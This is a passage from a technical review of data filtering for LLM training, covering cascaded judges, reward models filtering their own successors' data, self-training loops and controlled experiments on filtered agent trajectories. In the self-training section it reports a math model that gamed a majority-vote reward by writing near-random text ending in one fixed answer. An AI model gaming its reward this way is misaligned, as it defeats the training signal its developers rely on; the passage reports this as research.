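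The savings depend mostly on how many cases are clear. For two of the collections, Hou and colleagues made one version from the records on which the large model was most confident and another from those on which it was least confident. They then used all the large model's answers to calculate what share of the records each small model could have settled with the best possible thresholds. It was over 95 percent for the confident versions and under 35 percent for the others. Routing may therefore save less late in a pipeline, after earlier layers have removed the obviously bad responses.

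The thresholds need to be set on labelled examples from the same task, because the small language models were often overconfident. A score of 0.95 didn't mean that the large model would agree 95 percent of the time. The two thresholds don't have to be symmetrical. LOTUS and BARGAIN had almost the same potential savings, but BARGAIN achieved a much smaller share of them, and Hou and colleagues suggest its symmetrical thresholds may be part of the reason.

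An overall accuracy target is also risky when bad responses are rare, because a system can meet it while missing most of them. Hou and colleagues found that when the correct answer was "yes" for only a tenth of the records, the systems' F1 scores differed by more than 20 points, although the accuracy of LOTUS and BARGAIN stayed fairly stable. A developer should therefore set a separate target for defect recall.

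He, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeFilter*, add a middle stage. A small model first reads only the most relevant passages, then the full document if its first answer was too uncertain, and GPT-5.5 handles whatever is still unclear. Their example uses made-up costs of 1, 3 and 20 for the three stages and a record whose confidence scores are 0.85 on the passages and 0.90 on the full document:

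| First threshold | Second threshold | Stage that settles the record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | Passages | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | Full document | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | GPT-5.5 | 24 |

He and colleagues choose both thresholds together, because changing the first changes which records reach the second. Their method tests combinations on a sample labelled by GPT-5.5, keeps those with strong enough evidence that they meet the accuracy target, and picks the cheapest. The method guarantees only agreement with GPT-5.5, so the system can repeat that model's mistakes.

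Across 13 tests, the method sent an average of 14.6 percent of records to GPT-5.5, with a range of 2.5 to 31.2 percent. The conditions for saving money were much better than in Hou and colleagues' study because GPT-5.5 cost at least 25 times as much per token as the small model. The size of the saving is uncertain because the small model's price was a nominal figure, and He and colleagues warn that their cost totals may count some reused predictions and labels twice.

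### Two published pipelines

*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* describes three stages for filtering tasks in which a model must look up public data with a series of tool calls. The stages are ordered from least to most computation. The rules in the first stage remove near-duplicates, malformed items and tasks whose answer changes over time, such as a question about current traffic restrictions at motorway toll gates.

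In the second stage, an LLM judge removes tasks whose answer no program could check. It also looks for questions that give away their answer and for tool calls that have no effect on the final answer. The pipeline removes a task for either of these two faults only if two independent judges agree. Requiring agreement protects good tasks if the judges make different mistakes. The second judge needs to read only the tasks the first flagged, because the others will stay whatever it decides.

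The third stage solves every remaining task again from scratch and replaces the stored answer if the new solution is judged correct. A task takes about four tool calls on average, so it makes sense to run this stage last, when fewer tasks remain. But because this stage can repair answers, its position also affects which tasks the pipeline keeps. The first stage discards tasks whose stored answer is an error message, and solving some of those again might have produced a valid answer. The final dataset has 1,781 tasks, but the paper's description of the filters doesn't give the number removed at each stage.

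*UI-Oceanus* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for each stage. Its data consists of records of a program exploring small apps inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, rather than model-written responses. Each record contains a screen, an action such as a tap, and the screen that followed.

| Stage | Records before | Records after | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash on the structure of the screens | 20.8 million | 8.2 million | 39% |
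| Image hashes of the screenshots | 8.2 million | 4.3 million | 52% |
| Check by a vision-language model | 4.3 million | 3.4 million | 79% |

The first stage finds screens with the same layout but different content, such as two product pages from one shop. The second removes records in which nothing visibly changed, for example because the app was still loading. The third uses a 235-billion-parameter model to check whether the change on the screen makes sense as a result of the action.

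The two hashing stages use far less compute than the model and reject a larger share of records, so sorting by compute, by rejection rate or by c/(1 − p) would put the model last. Because it runs last, the model processes 4.3 million records instead of 20.8 million.

Both pipelines remove near-duplicates before a model checks what is left, so they can lose a good record if the copy they keep is faulty. In *UI-Oceanus*, the model rejected about 900,000 records, some of which probably had valid near-duplicates among the 16.5 million already removed. Checking one replacement for each rejected record would add at most 900,000 model calls, whereas running the model before deduplication would add 16.5 million.

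## When a reward model filters the data used to build a reward model

When developers retrain a reward model, the old one is a convenient filter for the new preference pairs because it already exists and scoring takes little compute. The old model's mistakes then affect what the new one learns.

### Four kinds of circularity

In the most direct case, a reward model selects the pairs that train its successor. Suppose 1,000 pairs all have correct labels, and the longer response is better in 600 of them. A reward model that favours length might agree with 90 percent of those 600 labels but only 60 percent of the other 400. If the developer keeps only the pairs where the model agrees with the label, 540 pairs remain from the first group and 240 from the second. The longer response is now better in 69 percent of the pairs, up from 60 percent. The successor will probably learn a stronger preference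 for length, even though every remaining label is correct.

A filter can also share a source with the labels it checks. Suppose an LLM judge labels the pairs, and the filter is a reward model trained on that judge's earlier labels. If the judge prefers answers that attribute winter to the Earth's distance from the Sun, the reward model has probably learned the same preference and will approve the judge's wrong labels. The connection may be less obvious, as in preference leakage, where a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own outputs.

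Filtering can also remove the poor responses that a reward model must learn to recognise. Fine-tuning data should exclude these responses, but a reward model needs them for comparison with good ones. If the developer builds preference pairs from responses that passed the whole pipeline, the truncated response A and the false response D never appear as rejected responses. The new reward model then scores such responses in an unfiltered pool without having trained on any.

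Finally, a developer may use one model both to filter and to evaluate. If a reward model agrees with the labels on 750 of 1,000 test pairs, and the developer cleans the test set by keeping only those 750, the model's measured accuracy rises from 75 to 100 percent. Scoring a new generator with the reward model that selected its training data is also misleading, because the selection favoured responses that the reward model overrates.

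### When the filter agrees with the label

A common filter keeps a preference pair only if a reward model agrees with its label. Suppose the labels are 80 percent correct and the reward model is 75 percent correct. If their errors are independent, both are correct on 60 percent of the pairs (0.8 × 0.75) and both are wrong on 5 percent (0.2 × 0.25). The filter keeps these 65 percent, so label accuracy rises from 80 to 92.3 percent (60/65), even though the reward model is less accurate than the original labels.

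The result changes if the two tend to be wrong on the same pairs:

| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 15% of pairs | Model repeats every label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Only the label correct | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Only the model correct | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Pairs kept | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Correct labels among those kept | 92.3% | 82.4% | 78.9% |

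In all three columns, the labels are 80 percent correct and the model is 75 percent correct. When the model repeats every label error, filtering makes the data worse because it removes only correctly labeled pairs.

Write a for the accuracy of the labels, f for the accuracy of the filter and w for the share of pairs on which both are wrong. The accuracy of the kept labels is

(a + f − 1 + w) / (a + f − 1 + 2w).

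With a = 0.80 and f = 0.75, this exceeds 80 percent only if w is below about 18.3 percent, so the gain depends on the errors being sufficiently independent.

The agreement rate doesn't show whether the labels and the filter make the same errors. In the table, agreement rises from 65 to 95 percent as the kept data gets worse. Agreement of 85 percent could also come from labels and a filter that are each 92 percent correct and make errors independently. More than 99 percent of the kept labels would then be correct. A developer who sees only the 85 percent can't tell this case from the one in the middle column.

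Some developers reverse the label when the filter disagrees with it, instead of discarding the pair. In the example above, if errors are independent, the filter is right on only 15 of every 35 disputed pairs, so reversing their labels would leave 57 percent of them wrong. Reversing labels helps only if the filter is more accurate than the labels.

### Self-training on confident labels

In self-training, a reward model labels new pairs and then trains on those labels. Several experiments have found that this improves the model, even though no second source is available to correct it.

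He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, started with about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. They then took these steps:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs whose labels were not hidden.
2. Have it predict the better response in every other pair.
3. Keep the predictions to which it gives a probability of at least 0.8.
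4. Train it again on these pairs and the original labelled ones.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark RewardBench 2.

| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels available at the start | 43,750 | 175,000 |
| Accuracy after training on these | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| After one round of self-training | 79.0% | 55.3% |
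| After two rounds | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| After three rounds | 84.2% | 62.5% |
| With all the labels | 86.2% | 65.8% |

With one sixteenth of the labels, self-training closed 88 percent of the gap between the partly trained Llama model and one trained on all the labels. Llama's gains shrank with each round, and Gemma barely improved in the third.

The threshold matters because, as He and colleagues note, training on all the predictions would not improve the model. Confident predictions are more often right, and learning from them may help the model with related pairs on which it was unsure. But the method works only if confidence tracks accuracy. A poor first model can label many pairs wrongly and pass the errors on to later rounds. The researchers acknowledge this risk, which the threshold reduces but does not eliminate.

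The averages can also hide a growing bias. The same procedure raised the average accuracy of PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, from 58.0 to 70.1 percent, but its accuracy on the "Chat Hard" part of the benchmark fell from 53.3 to 43.0 percent, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues attribute such drops to a conflict between the benchmark's ordinary chat questions, which favour longer answers, and the hard ones, which favour simpler answers. Self-training may therefore have strengthened a preference for longer answers, as in the example of 1,000 pairs.

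### Comparing the best response with the worst

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) found a way to make a reward model's own labels more reliable. They trained a first reward model on half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. For each remaining prompt, they generated 64 responses and used the reward model to select the best and the worst as a new preference pair. They then trained a second reward model on an equal mixture of human and generated pairs.

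They compared this with simpler ways of choosing the pair:

| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of the best of 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random responses, labelled by the model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best response and the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The win rate is how often the response chosen by the new reward model beat an ordinary response from the generator. A separate model trained on held-out human comparisons decided the winner.

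Ordinary self-training on random pairs slightly lowered accuracy, but pairing the best response with the worst raised it by 1.6 points, probably because these pairs are much easier to label correctly. In the earlier example, a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model orders two random responses correctly 75 percent of the time, but the best and worst of 64 more than 99 percent of the time, because their scores are so far apart.

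Pace and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose that, for every possible pair, the probability the reward model gives to one response being better is within ε of the true probability. As the number of responses grows, the label on the best-against-worst pair is correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. The argument has three steps:

1. With enough responses, some pair has a true preference probability close to 1, so the model gives that pair at least 1 − ε.
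2. The chosen pair is the one to which the model gives the highest probability, so it also gets at least 1 − ε.
3. The true probability for the chosen pair is at most ε lower, which leaves 1 − 2ε.

If ε is 0.1, at least 80 percent of the labels are correct. But the assumption has to hold for every pair, including those with the strangest responses the generator might write. Suppose the model gives a truncated response a 95 percent chance of beating a good one, when the true chance is 5 percent. Then ε is at least 0.9, and the guarantee allows any error rate. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a large pool also tends to select such cases. Pace and colleagues point out this risk but saw no sign of it with up to 64 responses.

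Keeping only the most confident of these pairs improved the results further. In earlier work on human labels, however, removing uncertain comparisons made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that human labels on close comparisons are still informative because people judge human preferences better than the first reward model does. The smaller dataset may also have contributed. An agreement filter may therefore do more harm to human labels than to generated ones.

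The method still needs a good first model. Its gains were smaller where the first reward model was less accurate, for example on a set of helpfulness comparisons with noisy labels. The researchers also repeated the process after using reinforcement learning to improve the generator. This reduced the gain in accuracy on the original human comparisons, but the reward model became better at choosing among the new generator's responses.

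### Voting, memory and collapse

A model can also check its own labels by judging each pair several times. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, did this with generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. For each pair, their method repeats these steps:

1. The model gives eight verdicts, and the program averages them.
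2. The program adds the average of the labels that the pair received in earlier rounds.
3. The side with the higher total becomes the new label. If the two averages cancel out, the pair has no effect in that round.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards verdicts that match the label, with a small bonus for critiques that closely resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair.

These are average scores across five benchmarks:

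| Source of the labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| People | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote of the current model | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM improved the two models by 2.4 and 2.6 points, more than training on human labels did. The accuracy of its labels rose from 80.25 to 91.5 percent during training. Without the memory of earlier labels, the 8B model scored 70.4, slightly below its score before training.

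The experiment used human labels to choose the training pairs, although the paper describes the method as free of them. The researchers removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. This left 12,098 pairs for the 8B model, including all those it consistently got wrong. Without human labels, a developer couldn't tell the pairs the model consistently gets wrong from those it already judges correctly, so the results may not carry over to an unlabelled pool.

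Self-training can also fail abruptly. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model by rewarding answers that matched the majority of its own 32 attempts. For the first 400 to 600 steps on one large set of problems, it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy on other tests then collapsed while its reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem, which earned the highest possible reward because all its attempts matched.

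This experiment trained a generator rather than a reward model, but the labels came from the same kind of loop. Agreement and accuracy rose together at first, then moved in opposite directions. Shafayat and colleagues say that a small validation set with correct answers is enough to tell when to stop training.

### What repeated selection does to the responses

Even a fixed reward model can narrow the data if a developer uses it repeatedly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a generator that trains repeatedly on selected samples of its own output. In each round, a selector picks each training sample from K generated candidates, choosing a candidate with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

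Let r* be the highest reward that the original generator can reach. The researchers prove that from one round to the next,

E_new[e^r] ≥ E_old[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_old[e^r] / e^(r*),

where E is the average over the generator's output and Var is the variance. The average therefore rises in every round in which the rewards still vary. It approaches the maximum, and the variance falls to zero. What remains is the part of the original output with the highest reward.

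The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The reward has an upper limit and stays the same in every round.
- The original generator has some chance of producing samples close to that limit.
- The generator trains only on selected samples.
- Training reproduces the distribution of the selected samples exactly, which would take unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

This can happen quickly even when the reward model's preference is moderate. Suppose half of a generator's responses are lists and half are paragraphs, and the reward model prefers a list to a paragraph two times out of three. With K = 2, a share p of lists becomes p² + (4/3)p(1 − p) in the next round. Lists rise from 50 percent to 58 percent after one round, 86 percent after five and 98 percent after ten.

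Mixing in unselected data prevents this. If two thirds of the training data in each round comes from the original half-and-half mixture, the share of lists settles at 54 percent. Ferbach and colleagues prove this more generally. Suppose each round uses λ selected samples for every sample from the original source. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the generator's distribution always stays within a fixed distance of the original, while the average of e^r still ends up higher than at the start. With K = 4, this guarantee requires that selected samples make up less than a quarter of the training data.

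The researchers also tested the idea on small images in ten categories, such as aeroplanes. Their reward was a classifier's confidence in its best guess, which doesn't explicitly favour any category. The categories' shares of the images still became increasingly unequal over repeated rounds, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. The shares stayed roughly equal when the researchers mixed in real images.

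The theorem covers the generator but not a reward model that changes between rounds. It still matters for the next reward model, which often trains on pairs of the generator's responses. If nearly all of those responses are lists that the current reward model scores highly, few of the pairs could correct the current model's preference for lists.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

The most detailed published example of filtering for a reward model combines model agreement with a large human effort. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and selected 26 million of them to train a series of reward models. More than 99 percent of the pairs contained prompts or responses written by language models. The best model trained only on the 26 million selected pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared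 with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters.

The work had two stages. The first covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People verified the labels in a gold set, and a group of language models labelled a silver set, with similar pairs from the gold set as examples in their prompts.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the gold labels over about nine months. They could use search engines and language models to check facts or run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. They labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

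Each round had three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver set and choose the version that does best on the gold set. This is the current reward model.
2. Look for new pairs that resemble the gold pairs on which the current model is wrong or unsure.
3. Have the language models label these new pairs, and add them to the silver set.

The second step is the reverse of an agreement filter, because it concentrates the new data where the current model makes mistakes. If the model gives the correct response in a gold pair a probability p of 0.5 or less, the program retrieves eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.

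The second stage dealt with the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. Under one of the two rules Liu and colleagues describe, the program keeps a pair without further checks if the current reward model gives the labelled winner a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, the group of language models decides. Liu and colleagues call the reward model's probability "confidence", but a threshold of 0.5 requires only that the model agrees with the label. If the label and the model share an error, the pair goes straight into the training data.

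The other rule adds a gold reward model, which the researchers trained only on human-verified pairs. The rule keeps a pair if the gold reward model agrees with its label and either the current reward model or the language models agree too. About five million pairs passed this rule.

The researchers also reversed the labels of pairs from the 14 million discards and added them to the training data, which raised the best average from 85.8 to 88.6. They released this version as an experiment because they had not checked the reversed pairs thoroughly.

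### Human checks of the filter

To test the second stage, Liu and colleagues took random samples of kept and reversed pairs and asked people which response was better. They repeated this with other reward models as the filter. The table shows how often people agreed with the resulting label.

| Filter | Kept pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
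| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Current reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Current and gold reward models | 86% | 92% |

Requiring both earlier models to agree worked no better than using the larger one alone. Two models from one series plausibly make largely the same mistakes, which would explain this. Combining the current and gold reward models did help, but the gold model alone accounted for most of the result.

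Even with the best filter, people disputed the labels on 14 percent of the kept pairs. If that rate held for all 26 million pairs, about 3.6 million would have disputed labels. Some of these labels may still be right, because people also disagree with one another. When annotators relabelled gold pairs without help from language models, they matched the original human label on 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective ones.

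The check also helps explain why reversing labels worked here, even though it would do harm in the example with 80 percent correct labels. If the rates in the last row applied to all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded pairs, the original public labels would have been right only about 59 percent of the time. With labels that poor, a good reward model is more accurate than the labels it corrects. The 59 percent figure is a rough estimate because the paper doesn't report the sample sizes or how often people agreed with the unfiltered labels.

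### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues tested parts of the process separately, starting from a seed model trained on the initial data. Adding pairs filtered only by language models raised its average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

In a further test, human annotators improved the seed model more when they had notes and tools to help them. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised its score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. The gain of 0.4 may mean little, because each group of pairs was different and models trained on the groups before curation had differed by up to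 0.6 points.

These component tests cover only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process for each variant would have taken too long. They therefore don't show how much each component contributed to the final models, whose data came mostly from the second stage.

Two other experiments cover more of the process. In one, on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the seed model. In the other, the researchers repeated all eight rounds using only the current reward model and language models as filters, with no human-labelled examples. These are the average benchmark scores:

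| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pairs | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Filtering without human guidance improved the score by 2.0 points over unfiltered data in the last round, and human guidance added another 4.8. Human guidance made an even larger difference for reversed pairs, which raised the score by 4.0 points in the last round with guidance but lowered it in six of the eight rounds without it. Those drops would be expected if the unguided filter was often wrong when it disagreed with the label.

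The version without guidance also used the pairs that the human-guided process had collected, so a fully automatic process might do worse. But the language models used for labelling date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may need less guidance.

The automatic gain of about three points over the seed model is similar to ConsistRM's gain of two to three points, though the two papers used different benchmarks. He and colleagues' Llama model gained 15 points, but it started with few labels, and using the hidden labels would have improved it only slightly more. Self-training seems to be a good way to get more out of existing labels, but there is less evidence that it can replace new ones.

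### Safeguards

A developer needs a set of gold labels that no model has filtered, so that it includes pairs on which the reward model disagrees with people. People can also bias the set by how they choose pairs. The Skywork annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so accuracy on their gold set may overstate accuracy on the whole pool. The developer should reserve some gold labels for the final test, as when testing a judge.

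The gold set can also measure how often the ordinary labels and the filter are wrong on the same pairs. Suppose that on 500 gold pairs the labels are wrong on 100 and the filter is wrong on 125. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 25. If both are wrong on 75, the filter catches only a quarter of the bad labels.

Filters trained differently are more likely to make different mistakes. A second reward model should use a different base model and, more importantly, labels from a different source. The gold reward model in Skywork-Reward-V2 was useful because its labels came from people. Where possible, the second filter should use another kind of evidence, such as unit tests or a reference answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of training with little human feedback, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that correlated errors become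 a greater risk as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

People should also audit a random sample of the pairs on which the label and the filter agree, and they should do so without seeing the label. Only these pairs can contain shared errors, where the label and the filter are both wrong. With 400 pairs, the estimated label accuracy will usually be within about four percentage points of the true value, which is enough to tell 92 percent from 82 percent. The developer should repeat the audit after each round, because the proportion of shared errors can grow as each reward model learns from data filtered by the previous one.

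Developers should store low-scoring responses separately, because a response that a layer removes from the fine-tuning data may still be useful as the rejected half of a preference pair. Recording which layer removed each response shows what kind of fault it has. The store should include truncated, repetitive and false responses as well as badly written ones. The reward model will have to choose between responses of similar quality, so it needs close pairs as well as pairs of very good and very bad responses. Human labels are most valuable for the close pairs.

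Evaluation should be done by people or by a model that had no part in the filtering. Pace and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on held-out human comparisons and also used GPT-4. They used PaLM 2 to label the pairs for a competing method, so that the labels would not come from the model that judged the results. In repeated self-training, the developer should run the independent evaluation after every round and return to an earlier version if the independent score falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

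## Testing whether the filtered data trains a better model

A filter that removes low-scoring responses always raises the average score of the rest, even if the score doesn't measure quality. If a developer gives each response a random score from a normal distribution and keeps the top half, the average score rises by 0.8 standard deviations and the average quality stays the same. Even an informative score exaggerates the improvement, because selection favours responses that the score overrates. The developer has to train models on the data and test them to find out whether filtering helped.

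### Four training sets

Suppose a filter keeps 60,000 of 100,000 responses. The developer trains one copy of a starting model on the filtered set and other copies on different sets, then compares each of them with the filtered-set copy.

| Compared with the filtered set | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 responses | Whether filtering is worth doing |
| A random 60,000 from the pool | Whether the filter chose better than chance |
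| The 40,000 rejected responses | Whether the rejected responses are worse training data |

For the last comparison, the developer should cut the filtered set to 40,000 as well. Testing the starting model shows whether training on any of the sets improved it.

Developers often don't compare filtered data with a random sample. *OnceSelect* (2026), on choosing data for models that read images, makes this comparison to test whether selection has benefits beyond making the training set smaller. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model scored 69.5 after training on all 62,562 reasoning examples, and 69.5 after training on the 15,607 with the best-structured reasoning. A random 15,607 gave 69.0, a difference well within the noise, so almost any quarter of the data would have worked about as well. Without the random sample, the filter would have appeared to find the useful quarter.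 The researchers had predicted that selection would beat the random sample by more than 2 points.

A random sample of the pool also has a different mix of prompts from the filtered set. *GraphForge* (2026), a paper on training agents for office work, avoids this difference by using the same 462 tasks in both sets. For each task, a judge picked the best of up to four attempts for the filtered set, and the comparison set used a random eligible attempt. This isolates the effect of choosing between responses, but it can't show the effect of dropping whole prompts.

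Training length can also distort the results. If every model makes two passes over its data, the model with more data gets more updates, so comparisons between sets of equal size should use the same number of training tokens. Comparing the filtered set with the full set is fair in a different sense, because the developer has already paid to generate all the data, but training on the full set takes more compute.

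Each training run should be repeated with different random seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points across seeds and each dataset gets three runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a gap of 2 points may be chance. Testing one trained model several times measures only part of this variation.

As with reward models, the evaluation must not use the same score or judge as the filter. A developer who tries many filters should also save some tests for the end, because the top result in a large comparison is usually partly due to luck.

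### A study where filtering halved the score

In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt generated tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on records of those attempts. They measured performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks written by people. Qwen3-8B solved about 2.5 percent of these tasks before fine-tuning.

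| Filter | Attempts kept | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.29 |
| Complete attempts only | 104,603 | 6.74% ± 2.20 |
| Successful attempts only | 83,448 | 5.06% ± 2.11 |

Pi and colleagues give two explanations: strict filtering discards more than half of the data, and failed attempts may show the model realistic errors and how to recover from them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a random sample the size of either filtered set (104,603 and 83,448 attempts). All the models probably made two passes over their data, the study's default. If so, the model trained on the unfiltered set also received about 2.5 times as many updates as the one trained on complete attempts.

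Another result in the study makes it less likely that filtering lowered the scores only by shrinking the dataset. The unfiltered data came from two sources. A model trained on only the 139,841 attempts at tasks built from a list of terminal skills scored 12.4 percent, as much as one trained on the whole set. A model trained on only the other 124,366 attempts, at tasks adapted from existing problems, scored 6.18 percent. Removing nearly half of the data therefore did not lower the score when the skill-based attempts remained. If the filters removed mostly skill-based attempts, the change in the mix could explain the lower scores.

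The tests used to identify successful attempts may also have been unreliable. A language model wrote them, and the researchers didn't generate reference solutions to check them against, so some "failed" attempts may have been correct. If the margins in the table are standard errors, the gap between no filter and complete attempts is 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for significance. The gap between no filter and successful attempts is 2.4 standard errors. On data adapted from existing mathematics, code and software problems, keeping only complete attempts made no significant difference.

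### Do failed attempts teach recovery?

*Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a smaller set that still contained failures, which helps distinguish between the two explanations. It used the same teacher and benchmark as the Nvidia study.

| Training data | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,700 attempts | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| 2,300 attempts, including failures | 12.4% | 18.0% |
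| 2,300 successful attempts | 10.1% | 15.7% |

Reducing the data lowered the score by 3.3 points, and removing the failures lowered it by another 2.3. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, 2.3 points is only two tasks, though both models' scores fell by the same amount. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the failed attempts cover harder tasks and also show recovery from errors. A filter that keeps only successes removes every task the teacher never solves.

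A more direct test found no benefit from training on more examples of error recovery. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on either the shortest or the longest of several successful attempts at each of about 1,100 hard tasks. The longest attempts contained more steps with errors, 3.8 on average against 2.7, and therefore more recoveries. But the models trained on them scored slightly lower, at 12.7 percent against 13.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model and 5.2 percent against 6.0 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

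Failed attempts can still be useful training data. Yang and colleagues trained the larger model on 2,500 failed attempts alone, and it solved 16.1 percent of the benchmark, compared with about 3 percent for the untrained model in the Nvidia study. The smaller model reached only 3.5 percent. The researchers argue that a capable model can learn from a failed attempt how to inspect files, act and check the result. A test of the final outcome doesn't measure these habits.

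*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports the opposite result for a much stronger model. The agents had to write programs that reproduced the behaviour of existing scientific software, and a verifier tested each program on hidden inputs. The researchers trained one set of models on verified attempts and another on failed ones, using the same teacher and the same number of training tokens. The models trained on verified attempts scored 53.56 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Those trained on failed attempts scored 46.82 percent, slightly below the 47.94 percent the model scored before this training. In 1,591 of the 2,781 workspaces the researchers examined, the agent's program gave the same output regardless of the hidden input. A model that can already use a terminal has little to learn from such attempts.

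Training on unfiltered data can make a model much worse. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the open model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 on five benchmarks before training. Its average fell to 0.205 after training on 1,181 unfiltered records of its own work and rose to 0.421 after training on 1,181 filtered records, so most of the filter's benefit came from preventing the drop.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes using a critic model to recover the valid parts of failed attempts, so a developer doesn't have to keep or discard each attempt whole. A filter can also select attempts by how the agent worked instead of whether it succeeded. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares these two kinds of filter for agents that train other models. Filtering by behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, and filtering by outcome gave 26.13. However, the outcome filter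 improved results in eight of 12 test settings and the behaviour filter in seven, so which filter is better depends on the measure.

### The OpenThoughts experiments

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of controlled tests for *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the paper on the OpenThoughts 3 dataset. In more than 1,000 experiments, they changed one step of their pipeline at a time and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting data. They chose between methods by the average score on eight mathematics, code and science benchmarks, and set aside four others until the end.

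One test of answer filters used 63,200 answers generated by DeepSeek-R1. Each filtered training set was a sample of 31,600 answers that passed a filter. The comparison sets included a random 31,600 of the original answers and all 63,200. The table shows the average score on the eight benchmarks after training on each subject's data. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5, so differences of less than about 1 point may be noise.

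| Filter | Code data | Mathematics data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200) | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Small classifier (fastText) | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| Shortest answers | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Longest answers | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| Answers that agree with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Answers GPT-4o-mini calls correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
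| No mixed languages | 40.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| No very long paragraphs | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| Contains a Python code block | 41.7 | – | – |

No filter clearly beat using all the answers, and Guha and colleagues left this step out of their final pipeline. Some filters did choose better than chance, though. On code, seven of the eight beat a random half of the answers by 0.8 to 2.5 points. If training compute were the main limit, the fastText filter would be attractive, because it matched the full code dataset with half as many examples.

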